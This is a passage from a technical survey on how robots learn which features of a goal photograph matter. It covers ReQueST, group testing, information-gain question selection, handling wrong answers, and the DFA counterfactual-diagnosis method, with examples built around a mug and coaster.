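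The mug scene shows the tradeoff. Suppose a green coaster has a usefulness of 0.5 and a log-probability of −2, while a mug hovering above the coaster has a usefulness of 0.9 and a log-probability of −12. With λ = 0, the robot asks about the hovering mug. With λ = 0.1, the green coaster scores 0.3 and the hovering mug −0.3, so the robot asks about the coaster. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.04.

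ReQueST uses four versions of J, each of which seeks a different kind of hypothetical:

- behavior on which several copies of the learned reward model disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the model
- behavior that the reward model rates highest, to reveal cases where it rewards the wrong thing
- behavior that it rates lowest, to collect examples of unsafe states
- behavior unlike anything the user has labeled so far

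The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in three domains. The first was recognizing handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, although the generative model was trained on all ten. In the second, an agent had to cross a flat map to a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The third was a car-racing video game.

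The researchers compared ReQueST with methods whose questions were limited to states an agent had reached by acting in the training environment. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good. On the map, it learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, while the agents trained by the other methods failed 75 percent of the time. Those methods had little chance of learning about the trap, because an agent that started in the far corner rarely reached it. When the researchers tested performance in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the other methods on the digits and the map, and sometimes did worse. In the racing game, it did better even though the training and test environments were identical, mostly because the other methods' questions lacked variety and rarely covered unsafe states.

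The best value of λ also differed between tasks. On the map, the researchers set λ to zero, so ReQueST could generate queries about any position, including the trap, without finding a route there. The digits needed an intermediate value. In the racing game, the trajectories were incomprehensible even when λ was high. The researchers fixed this by starting each trajectory from a real recorded state and constraining every later state to what the generative model predicted.

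ReQueST builds its hypotheticals from scratch instead of editing a goal example. Its objective doesn't keep the other features fixed, so a rejection doesn't show which feature was at fault. In the map task, each query contained one step and the simulated user judged only where it ended, which is the closest ReQueST comes to asking whether a final state is a success. A question about a finished scene usually doesn't need a whole trajectory, but generating one helps when the route could matter, for instance if the robot might spill coffee on the way to the coaster.

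Training the generative model also takes a lot of human time. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used ReQueST with real people in a more realistic simulated world. The participants spent 160 hours exploring safely to supply data for the model, and 10 hours giving feedback by sketching how the reward should rise and fall.

### Rearranging real objects

The robot can avoid artificial images by changing the real scene or asking the person to change it. Simon, the humanoid robot that learned about "houses", asked its teacher to swap one piece of an arrangement. The resulting scene is certain to be physically possible, and the person can see it at full size and from any angle.

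This method works best for position. Sliding the mug off the coaster changes little else, provided the robot can move it without turning the handle. Color is harder because the robot can't turn a blue coaster green. It has to find a green one, which may also be thicker, rounder or made of cork. Objects that differ in only one feature can be found in a set of toy blocks, but seldom in a kitchen cupboard.

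Physical changes also take time, and they destroy the goal example. The robot must either restore the original scene before testing another feature or let the changes accumulate. If the person does the rearranging, each question takes them far more effort than looking at a picture.

### Features that cannot change separately

Even a perfect editor would leave some side effects. Suppose the photograph shows a glazed ceramic mug, and the robot is testing whether its material matters. Steel, whether brushed or polished, shines differently from glaze, so changing the material also means changing the shine. If an image model draws steel with the same shine as the glaze, the result will probably look like gray ceramic, and the user will judge it as ceramic.

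For these two features, the matching model allows four goals: neither matters, only the material matters, only the shine matters, or both do. The robot shows a polished steel mug and the user says no. This rules out the first goal but leaves the other three.

Ceramic also comes in a matte finish, so the robot can change the shine alone. If the user accepts a matte ceramic mug, the shine is irrelevant and the material must have caused the first "no". If the user rejects it, the shine matters, but the material might matter too. No steel mug can show whether it does. A glossy plastic mug might, if its shine is close enough to the glaze, because the robot would then be changing only the material.

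If the house contains only ceramic and steel mugs, the robot doesn't need to find a plastic one. Under both remaining goals, glazed ceramic mugs are acceptable and steel or matte mugs are not, so the robot can use the same mugs whichever goal is correct. The uncertainty begins to matter when someone brings home a glossy plastic mug, and the robot should keep both goals on record until then.

A simulator can double a mug's mass without altering anything else, but the picture will look the same. The user would be approving the original image, so the robot has to mention the weight in words or let the user lift a heavier mug.

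### Impossible and dangerous scenes

An editor can also produce a scene that couldn't exist, such as a mug sunk halfway into its coaster. If the user says no, the robot can't tell whether they object to the new position or to the impossibility. If the user overlooks the error and says yes, the robot has a goal it can't reach.

VerifLM's simulator can catch many of these scenes. For tasks where the object must come to rest, it places the object in the proposed position and lets gravity act. It rejects the proposal if the object ends up too far from where it started, touches something it shouldn't, or still overlaps another object by more than 0.6 millimeters. Even the strictest movement setting lets the object shift by a quarter of its length, which is 2.5 centimeters for a ten-centimeter mug. A robot that used this check before asking a question should therefore show the user the settled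 scene and record the settled position, not the proposed one.

Only the final scene has to be possible. The agent could not have made ReQueST's jumps across the map, but the jumps ended in places it could reach, and the labels were useful.

Many possible scenes are too dangerous to try, such as a pan of hot oil at the edge of a stove. The user can reject a picture of such a scene without anyone getting hurt. ReQueST learned about the trap this way, without entering it. But this safety depends on how the editor's training data was collected. Reddy and colleagues trained their generative models mostly on random behavior, which can itself lead into unsafe states. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the risk, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random behavior. The 2022 study used safe demonstrations. However, a model trained only on safe behavior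 may draw unsafe states less accurately, because it has no examples of them.

Pictures can also hide danger. A user who can't see that the oil is hot or the pan's handle is loose may approve a scene they wouldn't allow in their kitchen.

### Asking people about edited images

Showing a user an edited goal image and asking whether it still counts as the goal combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately. The closest match for the question comes from image classification. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) edit an image until a classifier changes its output, then show a teacher the original and edited versions and ask whether the feature that defines the class has changed.

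In one dataset, few of the blond people were men, so a classifier could learn to use sex as a clue to hair color. When the system tried to alter a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier would label it "not blond", it sometimes produced a blond man. The teacher would label the new picture "blond", and the system would add it to the training data with that label. The unintended change of sex is useful here because it shows what the classifier was relying on. The teacher can be a person, but the researchers consider that impractical for thousands of images and also use automated teachers. Hair color has a correct answer that any teacher could give, but only the mug's owner can say whether a green coaster will do.

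*ImageInThat* (2025) lets people show a robot what to do by dragging objects around in a picture of the scene. The system suggests next steps, which users can accept or reject. Rejecting a suggestion means only that the user doesn't want that step next, not that the resulting scene would be a failure. The editor doesn't simulate physics, so a user who wants an orange in a bowl can only place it on top of the bowl, and may wonder whether the robot has understood.

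In *PROVE* (2026), one model draws a plausible picture of the finished task, and a second model uses it to make the conditions for success more precise. For example, it can add that an object must be fully inside a container and no longer in the robot's grip. The second model's prompt includes a warning that the picture shows only one possible outcome and may contain errors. Because this model takes the user's place, the new conditions reflect what usually counts as success rather than what the particular user wants.

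*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) includes a comparison method with nearly the opposite combination. It adapts ReQueST to begin with an expert's demonstration and ask about single states from a physics simulator. Each state is accepted or rejected, as in a success question, but by an oracle, a stand-in for the user that already knows the right answer.

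## How many variants to show and in what order

An editor can produce far more variants than anyone would agree to judge, so the robot has to learn which features matter from a handful of them. If a scene has 16 features, each with only one alternative value, there are 65,535 variants besides the goal example.

### Membership queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how a learner can identify an unknown set by asking a teacher about it. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one element, and the teacher says whether it belongs to the set. For a success question, the elements are finished scenes, and the unknown set contains the ones the user would count as success.

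Angluin also considered equivalence queries, in which the learner presents a complete guess and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample. In the mug scene, the robot might say, "I think you want any mug on any coaster, with its handle to the right." The user would have to agree or think of a scene where the description is wrong. Angluin doubted that even an expert would answer such questions correctly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) leaves them out for the same reason. Its learner instead asks non-expert users to classify examples and give hints in ordinary language.

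Angluin's results also show how many questions the photograph can save. Suppose each of n features has two possible values, and the robot knows only that one exact combination of values counts as success. Without a photograph, each "no" rules out a single combination, so the robot may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions to find the right one, which is 15 for four features and 1,023 for ten. With a photograph, the robot starts with a successful scene, and n questions are enough to find out which of its features matter.

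### One feature at a time

Let C be the set of features the robot changes to make a variant, and R the set of task-relevant features. Under the matching model, the variant counts as success exactly when C and R have no feature in common. If the robot changes only feature i, a "no" means that i is in R and a "yes" means that it isn't. After asking about each of the n features this way, the robot knows R.

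No other method can guarantee a shorter conversation if any set of features might matter. A conversation of T yes-or-no questions can produce at most 2ᵀ different sequences of answers. If T is less than n, there are fewer sequences than the 2ⁿ possible sets R, so at least two sets lead to the same answers and the robot can't tell which is right. This is true even if the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers, and it also applies to yes-or-no feature questions such as "Does the color matter?"

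### Changing a whole group

The robot can do better with group testing if it has reason to think that few features matter. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the method to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed screening soldiers for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. A negative test meant that no one in the group had the disease, while a positive test meant that at least one soldier did, and further tests could show who.

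A robot can test features the same way, for example by changing the coaster's color, the mug's color, the tablecloth and the position of a nearby plant in one variant. A "yes" shows that none of the four matters, while a "no" shows only that at least one does.

Suppose at most two of 16 features matter. There are 137 possible sets of relevant features, made up of one empty set, 16 sets of one feature and 120 sets of two. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 128 possibilities, so no strategy can guarantee identifying the right set with fewer than eight questions.

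Repeated halving comes close to this bound:

1. The robot changes all 16 features. A "yes" means that none matters, and the conversation is over.
2. After a "no", it changes only eight of them. Another "no" means that a relevant feature is among those eight. A "yes" clears them, so a relevant feature must be among the other eight.
3. It halves the suspect group again until one feature is left. Finding the first relevant feature takes at most five questions, including the opening one.
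4. It puts that feature back to its original value and repeats the process with the remaining features, which takes at most five more.

The total is at most ten. But the opening question provides almost no information, because the user will say no for 136 of the 137 possible sets. Aldridge and colleagues describe a refinement based on Hwang's work, which starts with smaller groups that each contain about one relevant item on average.

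For 16 features, four groups of four work even better. The robot shows four variants, each with a different group changed. If two groups fail, each contains exactly one relevant feature, which the robot finds in two more questions by repeatedly halving the group. If only one group fails, the robot tests its four features separately. Either way, it needs at most eight questions, which is the fewest possible.

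| Strategy for 16 features, at most two relevant | Most features changed in one variant | Most questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 16 |
| Pairs, then single features | 2 | 10 |
| Groups of four, then smaller groups | 4 | 8 |
| Repeated halving from the full set | 16 | 10 |

The number of questions saved grows with the length of the list. With 100 features and at most three relevant, there are 166,751 possible sets, so the counting bound is 18 questions, compared with 100 at one question per feature. Aldridge and colleagues show that, in general, finding k relevant features among n takes about k log₂(n/k) questions, plus a number proportional to k.

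The guess that at most two features matter may be wrong. In the groups-of-four strategy, the robot could miss a third relevant feature if it shares a failed group with another relevant feature. The robot can check for this with one extra variant that changes every feature it has classed as irrelevant. If the user says no, at least one of those features matters.

Group changes stop helping when a large share of the features matter. Suppose each feature independently has probability q of being relevant. The user will then accept a change to two features with probability (1 − q)². Once q reaches about 0.382, a "no" is so likely that testing one feature at a time is the best strategy on average. A robot that has used a language model to cut its list from 40 features to six may well face a q this high, because the filter should have removed mostly irrelevant features.

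Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, tested whether children notice this difference. They gave 104 children aged 7 to 13 a box with six switches that lit up if at least one working switch was on. Some children heard that only one switch worked, so their best strategy was to turn on several at once. Others heard that only one was broken, so any two switches would light the box and only testing one switch at a time was informative. In their first test, 50 percent of the first group turned on several switches, compared with 29 percent of the second.

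### Choosing the variant that divides the goals most evenly

These strategies are special cases of generalized binary search, described in Nowak's *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009). The robot lists every goal that fits the answers so far. For each possible variant, it counts how many of those goals the variant would satisfy and how many it would not. It shows the variant for which the two counts are closest, then drops the goals that the user's answer contradicts.

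With 16 features and at most two relevant, changing one feature splits the 137 possible goals into 121 that the variant satisfies and 16 that it doesn't. Changing four gives 79 and 58, changing five gives 67 and 70, and changing all 16 gives 1 and 136. Five gives the most even split, so the rule starts by changing five features. When any set of features could be relevant, changing one feature always splits the goals in half, while changing two splits them one to three, so the rule tests one feature at a time.

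The rule looks only one question ahead, so it doesn't always lead to the fewest questions. Finding the best complete plan is NP-complete, so no one knows a fast method that works for every large problem. Nowak proves that, under certain geometric conditions, the rule needs at most a constant multiple of log₂ N questions for N goals. Any method needs at least log₂ N in the worst case.

Thirty features allow more than a billion sets R, so even the simple rule becomes impractical if the robot has to list every goal. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several learners on the same data and asking about the case on which they disagree most. A robot could draw 100 goals at random from those that fit the answers so far, then look for a variant that about 50 of them would accept. The Simon robot also used disagreement to choose its questions.

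### Taking the robot's expectations into account

Counting goals treats them all as equally probable. A robot usually knows better, because a language model or earlier conversations may suggest that a mug's position matters more often than its color. It can combine such a prior with the answers by choosing the variant with the highest *expected information gain*:

IG(C) = H(answer) − H(answer | R).

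H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the goal. If users never make mistakes, the second term is zero, and the gain depends only on the probability p that the user will say yes:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is largest, at one bit, when p is one half. If the features are independent, and qᵢ is the prior probability that feature i matters, then p is the product of (1 − qᵢ) over all the features the robot changes.

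Suppose the robot starts the mug conversation with these probabilities:

| Feature | Probability that it matters | Gain from changing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| Handle's direction | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
| Mug's color | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| Coaster's color | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |

The best first variant changes the last three features together and leaves the mug on the coaster. The user will accept it with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the answer provides almost exactly one bit of information. After a "yes", only the mug's position is left to check, so the robot asks two questions in total.

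If the robot follows the rule to the end, it asks 3.1 questions on average, compared with four if it always tests one feature at a time. No strategy could average fewer than 2.54, the total entropy of the four features. But the rule makes conversations with unusual users longer. Someone who wants the mug to be on the coaster and the coaster to be blue would face six questions, and the worst case is seven.

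*CRED* (2026), in which a robot asks people to compare trajectories, uses the same measure because it directly gives the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. Merker and colleagues also use it to choose pairs of trajectories, which leads their robot toward pairs that differ in the features that, by the robot's estimate, the demonstrations left underspecified.

A disagreement measure that ignores the prior can lead to different choices. In the mug scene, it would rate all four single changes equally, even though the robot is already 90 percent sure about one of them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares disagreement with information gain for a robot that learns a person's goal by watching how they react to its movements. In that setting, each state's disagreement score is fixed, while its information gain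 changes with the robot's beliefs. According to the paper, information gain may draw a robot toward states that it is uncertain about but that are unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Users sometimes misread a picture or press the wrong button. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, even a question that divides the goals equally yields only 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. Aldridge and colleagues show that no group-testing strategy can reliably learn more than this per question when random errors flip the results at that rate. The 137 possible sets represent 7.1 bits of uncertainty, so the robot would need more than 13 questions to identify the right one reliably, compared with eight if every answer were correct.

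If a robot asks eight questions once each and accepts every answer, the chance that all eight are right is only 43 percent. Asking each question three times and using the majority answer reduces the error rate per question from 10 percent to 2.8 percent and raises the chance of eight correct results to 80 percent, but it takes up to 24 questions.

Nowak proposes a more efficient method in which the robot gives every goal a weight and never rules one out completely. After each answer, the robot multiplies the weights of the goals that predicted the answer by, say, 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to one. A goal that loses weight because of a mistaken answer can regain it when later answers support it. Nowak proves that, under the same conditions as before, this method needs only a constant multiple of log₂ N questions, whereas the known guarantees for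 repetition grow faster.

Both methods assume that errors are independent. But if a user fails to notice that the handle has moved, showing the same picture again may not help. The robot would do better to test the handle in a different variant, perhaps together with a feature it has already cleared.

### Features with several acceptable values

The strategies so far also rely on the matching model, so they fail for a user who would accept a blue or green coaster but not a red one.

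The robot has to ask about each color to find all the acceptable ones. With m possible values, 2ᵐ⁻¹ sets of acceptable values include the one shown, so the robot needs m − 1 success questions in the worst case. Group changes can't reduce that number, because one coaster can't be green and red at once. Four features with four values each give the 4,096 goals counted earlier, and telling them apart takes 12 questions. Asking "What colors can it be?" could replace several of these questions.

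Distances are easier, because their values have an order. Suppose the user accepts the mug where it is but rejects it 40 centimeters to the right, with one boundary in between. The robot tries 20 centimeters. If the user accepts that, the boundary is between 20 and 40, and otherwise it is between 0 and 20. Each answer halves the range, so six questions narrow it from 40 centimeters to 0.625, while testing every centimeter could take 39 questions.

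Wang and Dughmi (2026) give the general result in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. To locate a boundary with error ε, a learner that chooses its own questions needs a number of questions that grows with log(1/ε), whereas one given random examples needs a number of examples that grows with 1/ε.

The acceptable region usually has a boundary on each side. Wang and Dughmi show that such an interval can be hard to find, because a learner that doesn't know where it lies may have to try one position after another until a person accepts one. A robot with a goal example can skip this search because the photograph already shows an acceptable position. If it also knows a rejected position 40 centimeters away on each side, it can find both boundaries in 12 questions.

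Bisection fails if there is more than one acceptable region. A user may want the mug either on its coaster or back on the shelf, but nowhere in between. The robot would find the edge of the first region and never learn about the second.

Wang and Dughmi also show why an editor is more useful than a collection of existing pictures. Suppose the mug must stay on one side of a straight line across the table, which could run at any angle, so that a child can't reach it. If the robot can ask only about photographs it already has, the number of questions it needs may grow with 1/ε. If it can place the mug anywhere in a new picture, the number grows with log(1/ε).

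### Relations and combinations

Suppose the user wants the mug and the coaster to be different colors. The robot changes the blue coaster to white, and the user says yes. It goes back to the photograph, changes the red mug to white, and gets another yes. It concludes that neither color matters and later puts a white mug on a white coaster, which the user rejects.

A designer could prevent this by adding a feature for whether the two colors match. But 16 features already form 120 pairs, which is too many to test one by one.

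Two features can also substitute for each other. For example, the mug in the photograph might be red and have the owner's initials on it, and the owner might need only one of these features to recognize it. The owner would accept a white mug with initials or a red mug without them, but not a white mug without initials. If the robot starts from the photograph each time and changes one feature, it gets two yeses and again concludes that neither feature matters.

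Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, use two definitions that explain the mistake. A feature is *relevant* if changing it alters the answer in at least one scene, and *sensitive* at a particular scene if changing it there alters the answer. Single changes to the photograph reveal only the features that are sensitive there, so they miss the color and the initials, which are relevant but not sensitive at that scene. People may miss features in the same way. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* points out that someone who tests objects one at a time won't discover an effect that requires two of them together.

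Angluin's procedure solves the problem of the initials without adding any questions. The robot keeps each change that the user accepts instead of starting each change from the photograph. It paints the mug white and gets a yes, then removes the initials from the white mug and gets a no. It restores the initials and concludes that they are required. The resulting goal is stricter than necessary because it excludes the plain red mug, but the user would accept every scene that satisfies it.

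This also suits a robot that rearranges real objects, because it doesn't have to restore the original scene after each accepted change. An image model can apply all the accepted changes to the original photograph at once.

The guarantee holds only if restoring a feature to its original value never turns a success into a failure. This condition fails for the user who wants the mug and coaster to be different colors. That user accepts a blue mug on a red coaster, but restoring the coaster to its original blue makes the colors match.

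If the features can interact in any way, the number of questions rises steeply. Suppose the answer depends on at most d of the n features. Bshouty and Costa report that a deterministic learner needs on the order of 2ᵈ log n questions to be certain of the goal. For every group of d features, the robot has to show each combination of their values in at least one variant. If it never shows one combination and the user accepts everything else, the robot can't tell a user who accepts all scenes from one who rejects only that combination. A goal example doesn't help, because both users accept it.

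The extra variant that changes every supposedly irrelevant feature gives a partial check with one more question. It would show the user the white mug without initials, and their answer would reveal the mistake. If the user says no, the robot can split the changed features into two halves and test each separately. Under the matching model, the user must reject at least one half. If both pass, either a combination of features matters or the user made a mistake. Repeated halving would usually miss this because, when the first half passes, it assumes the fault is in the second half and doesn't test it.

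### How far to move from the photograph

The savings from group changes depend on the user judging a scene with many changes as accurately as a scene with one. A picture with a white mug, an orange coaster, a bare table and the handle on the left may look like a different task. Some users will say no because the scene seems strange or they can't tell what the robot is asking. Wang and Dughmi note that researchers have often considered freely invented queries impractical because they can be unnatural or hard to interpret.

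More changes also give the editor more chances to make a mistake. If each edit has an independent 10 percent chance of an objectionable side effect, 34 percent of variants with four edits and 57 percent of those with eight will have at least one. After each mistaken "no", the robot would ask more questions to find a relevant feature that isn't there.

Changing features in small groups achieves most of the possible reduction in questions. In the example with 16 features, changing two at a time reduces the maximum from 16 questions to ten, and changing four reduces it to eight, which larger groups can't improve on. If a robot can change at most g features in one picture, it needs at least n/g questions to test each of n features once, which is still far fewer than n when g is three or four.

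The robot can account for this loss of accuracy when it chooses a variant, much as ReQueST weighs usefulness against realism. Suppose it subtracts 0.05 bits for every feature it changes. In the four-feature mug scene, changing the handle alone scores 0.83, changing the handle and the mug's color 0.89, and changing the coaster's color as well 0.85. The robot would change two features instead of three, because the third adds only 0.01 bits before the penalty. The right penalty depends on how much accuracy people lose with each additional change, which would have to be measured in experiments with users.

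Some features can't be tested with a picture. In Angluin's example, an expert can classify X-rays of possible tumors, but the learning system can't easily generate a realistic X-ray with exactly the features it wants to test. Angluin suggests it may be more reasonable to ask about a general description instead. A household robot that can't draw a convincing cork coaster could likewise ask whether the coaster's material matters.

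## Finding the change that would have made a failed robot succeed

In the strategies so far, the robot chooses each question by how many of the user's possible goals the answer would rule out. It can also choose questions by examining its own mistakes. If it crashes while fetching a glass mug but would have succeeded with a ceramic one, the mug's material is worth asking about.

Peng and colleagues designed DFA (Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation) for a robot that leaves the factory with a working policy and then encounters objects it has never seen. When the robot fails, the user demonstrates the task once. DFA searches for the smallest change to the starting scene that would have made the robot act as the user did, then asks the user whether the changed feature should matter.

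DFA edits the scene as it was before the robot moved, and it needs a failure and a demonstration first. The policy's behavior, not the user's judgment, determines which edit the user sees. The user then answers a question about a feature ("Should the mug's material matter?"), with the edited scene as an illustration. This differs from editing a photograph of a finished task and asking the user whether the task still counts as done.

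Peng and colleagues also define relevance by the robot's actions rather than the finished scene. They call a feature task-irrelevant if changing it should not alter what the robot does.

*Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* distinguishes a robot that fails because it has inferred the wrong goal from one that fails because it doesn't know how to reach the right goal. DFA has to deal with both kinds of failure. The glass mug may look unfamiliar, or the factory may have trained the robot for a different task than the user has in mind. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the factory trains a robot to fetch apples when told "get the fruit", but the user would accept any fruit.

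### The concept vector and the editor

DFA describes a scene s with a vector Φ(s), whose entry φᵢⱼ gives object i's value for a feature j (called a concept), such as color or material. Each entry is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the value, or all zeros if the object is absent. If the possible materials are ceramic, metal and glass, in that order, a glass mug's material entry is (0, 0, 1).

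An edit, Δφ, is the difference between two such descriptions. Changing the mug from glass to ceramic is the edit (1, 0, −1), because adding it to (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 0). The same notation can also represent adding or removing an object.

The edited scene is

s′ = Φ⁻¹(f(Φ(s), Δφ), s).

Φ first turns the image into a list of concepts, f then applies the edit to the list, and Φ⁻¹ draws an image that fits the new list. Φ⁻¹ also receives the original image, which supplies everything the list leaves out. Peng and colleagues assume that all three functions are available and suggest simulators and image-editing models as ways to provide them. An image-editing model would bring the side effects described earlier.

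### The smallest edit that works

The search adapts a method for explaining image classifiers. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took two pictures that a classifier labeled as different kinds of bird and looked for the fewest regions they could copy from the second picture into the first to change its label. The search has to copy as little as possible because replacing the whole picture would also change the label but explain nothing. In one example, the explanation was the bird's beak.

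A policy produces a sequence of actions instead of one label, so DFA compares sequences. Let hₜ be the user's action at time step t, and bₜ the policy's action at the same step when it starts from the edited scene s₀′. DFA looks for the edit that minimizes the number of changed concepts,

Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s₀)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀′)ᵢⱼ],

subject to |bₜ − hₜ| < ε for every t.

The bracket equals 1 when a concept has changed and 0 when it hasn't. The number ε sets how closely the policy has to match the user.

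Suppose the robot has crashed into the coffee table while fetching a tall glass mug. The user demonstrates the task, and DFA runs the policy on several edited scenes, with ε set to 0.3:

| Edit to the starting scene | Concepts changed | Largest difference from the user's actions | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | No |
| Table from brown to white | 1 | 1.9 | No |
| Mug from tall to short | 1 | 1.6 | No |
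| Mug from glass to ceramic | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Mug to ceramic and table to white | 2 | 0.1 | Yes |

DFA chooses the ceramic mug. Changing the table as well brings the policy slightly closer to the user, but extra closeness doesn't count once every difference is below ε, and the edit changes one more concept.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that several edits of the same size sometimes work, which is one reason DFA asks the user to check its diagnosis. The search can also miss explanations that need more edits. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) looks for an *irreducible* set of changes, meaning one that would stop working if any part were left out. Suppose the robot would also have succeeded with the glass mug if the table and the wall behind it had both been white, but not if only one of them had been. That pair of changes is irreducible, but DFA would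 not report it, because changing the mug's material takes only one edit.

The constraint is strict because the policy has to match the user at every step. DFA would reject an edit that led the policy to carry the ceramic mug safely around the other side of the table, because its actions would differ from the user's. Unsteady demonstrations can also make DFA reject good edits. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of falling within ε, all 20 steps of a short task will do so only 36 percent of the time. With a larger ε, DFA would accept more good edits, but also some under which the robot still fails. Peng and colleagues note that DFA could use a measure that compares whole trajectories instead.

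### From the failure to new training data

The complete procedure has six steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once from the same starting scene.
3. DFA edits the starting scene and runs the policy, looking for the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration.
4. DFA shows the user the failed attempt and the matching one, identifies the changed concept, and asks whether it should affect the task.
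5. If the user says it shouldn't, DFA copies the demonstration once for each possible value of the concept. The images change, but the actions stay the same.
6. DFA fine-tunes the policy on the demonstration and any copies, then repeats the process if the robot still fails.

If the owner of the glass mug says that material doesn't matter, the robot trains on the demonstration with ceramic, metal and glass mugs. If the owner considers the glass object a cup, so its material matters, DFA makes no copies and the robot learns only from the single demonstration.

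The copies are a form of data augmentation, and designers often choose what to vary without asking the user. *CIVIL* (2025) points out that if a user wants the robot to handle objects of a specific color, training it on images with varied colors can confuse it further. DFA's question to the user is meant to prevent this.

Answering the question takes the user much less time than giving the demonstration. In MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Peng says a user should be able to demonstrate with one mug instead of 30,000. But if the robot fails in ten different ways, DFA needs ten demonstrations. *Mulligan*, a system for collecting training data on real robots, also uses demonstrations from the scene where a policy has just failed. According to *Mulligan* (2026), each one takes an operator as long as any full demonstration, so operators choose when to record one instead of doing so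 after every failure. *Mulligan* calls these recordings "counterfactual demonstrations", but in DFA that term means the policy's successful run in an edited scene.

### Why DFA asks so few questions

With DFA, the robot asks the user about a feature only if changing it would have made a failed attempt succeed. If a kitchen scene has 20 features and the policy fails only because of the mug's material, the user answers one question. The robot does not yet need to ask about the other 19 features.

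The saving depends on two separate facts about each feature, namely whether the policy responds to it and whether it should.

| | Should affect the robot's actions | Should not affect them |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy responds to the feature** | DFA may ask, and the user's answer prevents harmful copies | DFA may ask, and the copies teach the policy to ignore the feature |
| **Policy ignores the feature** | DFA never asks, and the policy stays wrong | No question is needed |

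People would struggle to guess which features a policy responds to. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied places. Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut the policy's success rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

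Sensitivity also varies from one policy to another. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested two simulated policies that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in ordinary scenes. Changing the appearance of the table and background reduced the success rate to 9 percent for the policy that passed a cube between two arms, but only to 71 percent for the policy that stacked cubes. With irrelevant objects added near the target, the cube-passing policy succeeded 33 percent of the time and the stacking policy never succeeded. A fixed list of questions would therefore suit some robots better than others. DFA avoids this problem by testing the policy itself.

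The robot asks fewer questions but has to do far more computing. In the largest of Peng and colleagues' test environments, an object can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colors. With two objects on the table, there are 216 ways to change one concept and 16,144 ways to change two. Trying every combination would take more than 5.5 million runs of the policy.

### What the search cannot find

DFA can't identify a feature that matters to the user if the policy ignores it. Users may not notice the problem if the robot appears to succeed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The agent reached the coin reliably and seemed to have learned to look for it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. A user who watched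 only the original levels would have reported no failures for DFA to examine.

Moving the coin makes the agent fail but doesn't solve the problem. The user would demonstrate how to collect the coin, and DFA would look for an edit that made the agent act as demonstrated. But an agent that ignores the coin acts the same way wherever the coin is, so no edit to the coin's position would bring its actions closer to the demonstration.

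*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows the same limitation in generated images. It compares two methods for altering frames of Atari games so that an agent would choose a different action. One Space Invaders agent couldn't see the laser cannon. Neither method moved the cannon in the examples for this agent, even when the new action was the opposite of the old one. For an ordinary agent, both methods sometimes changed the cannon.

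Robots that take written instructions can also have this flaw. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. A policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 percent of trials with its instructions and 69.1 percent without them. It could often infer the task from the scene because it had seen each scene with particular tasks during training. When they gave it a different feasible instruction, it touched the correct object 4.7 percent of the time and completed the old task 78.6 percent of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly reports that when the instruction named a different target object, the models nearly always went for the original one.

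Even when DFA finds an edit that works, the robot may ask the user about the wrong feature. Suppose a robot always fetches the nearest mug. It succeeds when the user's red mug is nearest, but when a guest's white mug is nearer, it fetches that instead. The user then demonstrates fetching the red mug. Removing the white mug would have made the robot succeed, but painting it red would not, because the robot would still have fetched the nearest mug. The robot therefore asks whether the white mug should affect the task, and the user says no. The new training data shows the robot passing a nearer mug to reach a farther one. The robot could learn to fetch the farther mug as easily as the red one, and it never asks about the red mug's color.

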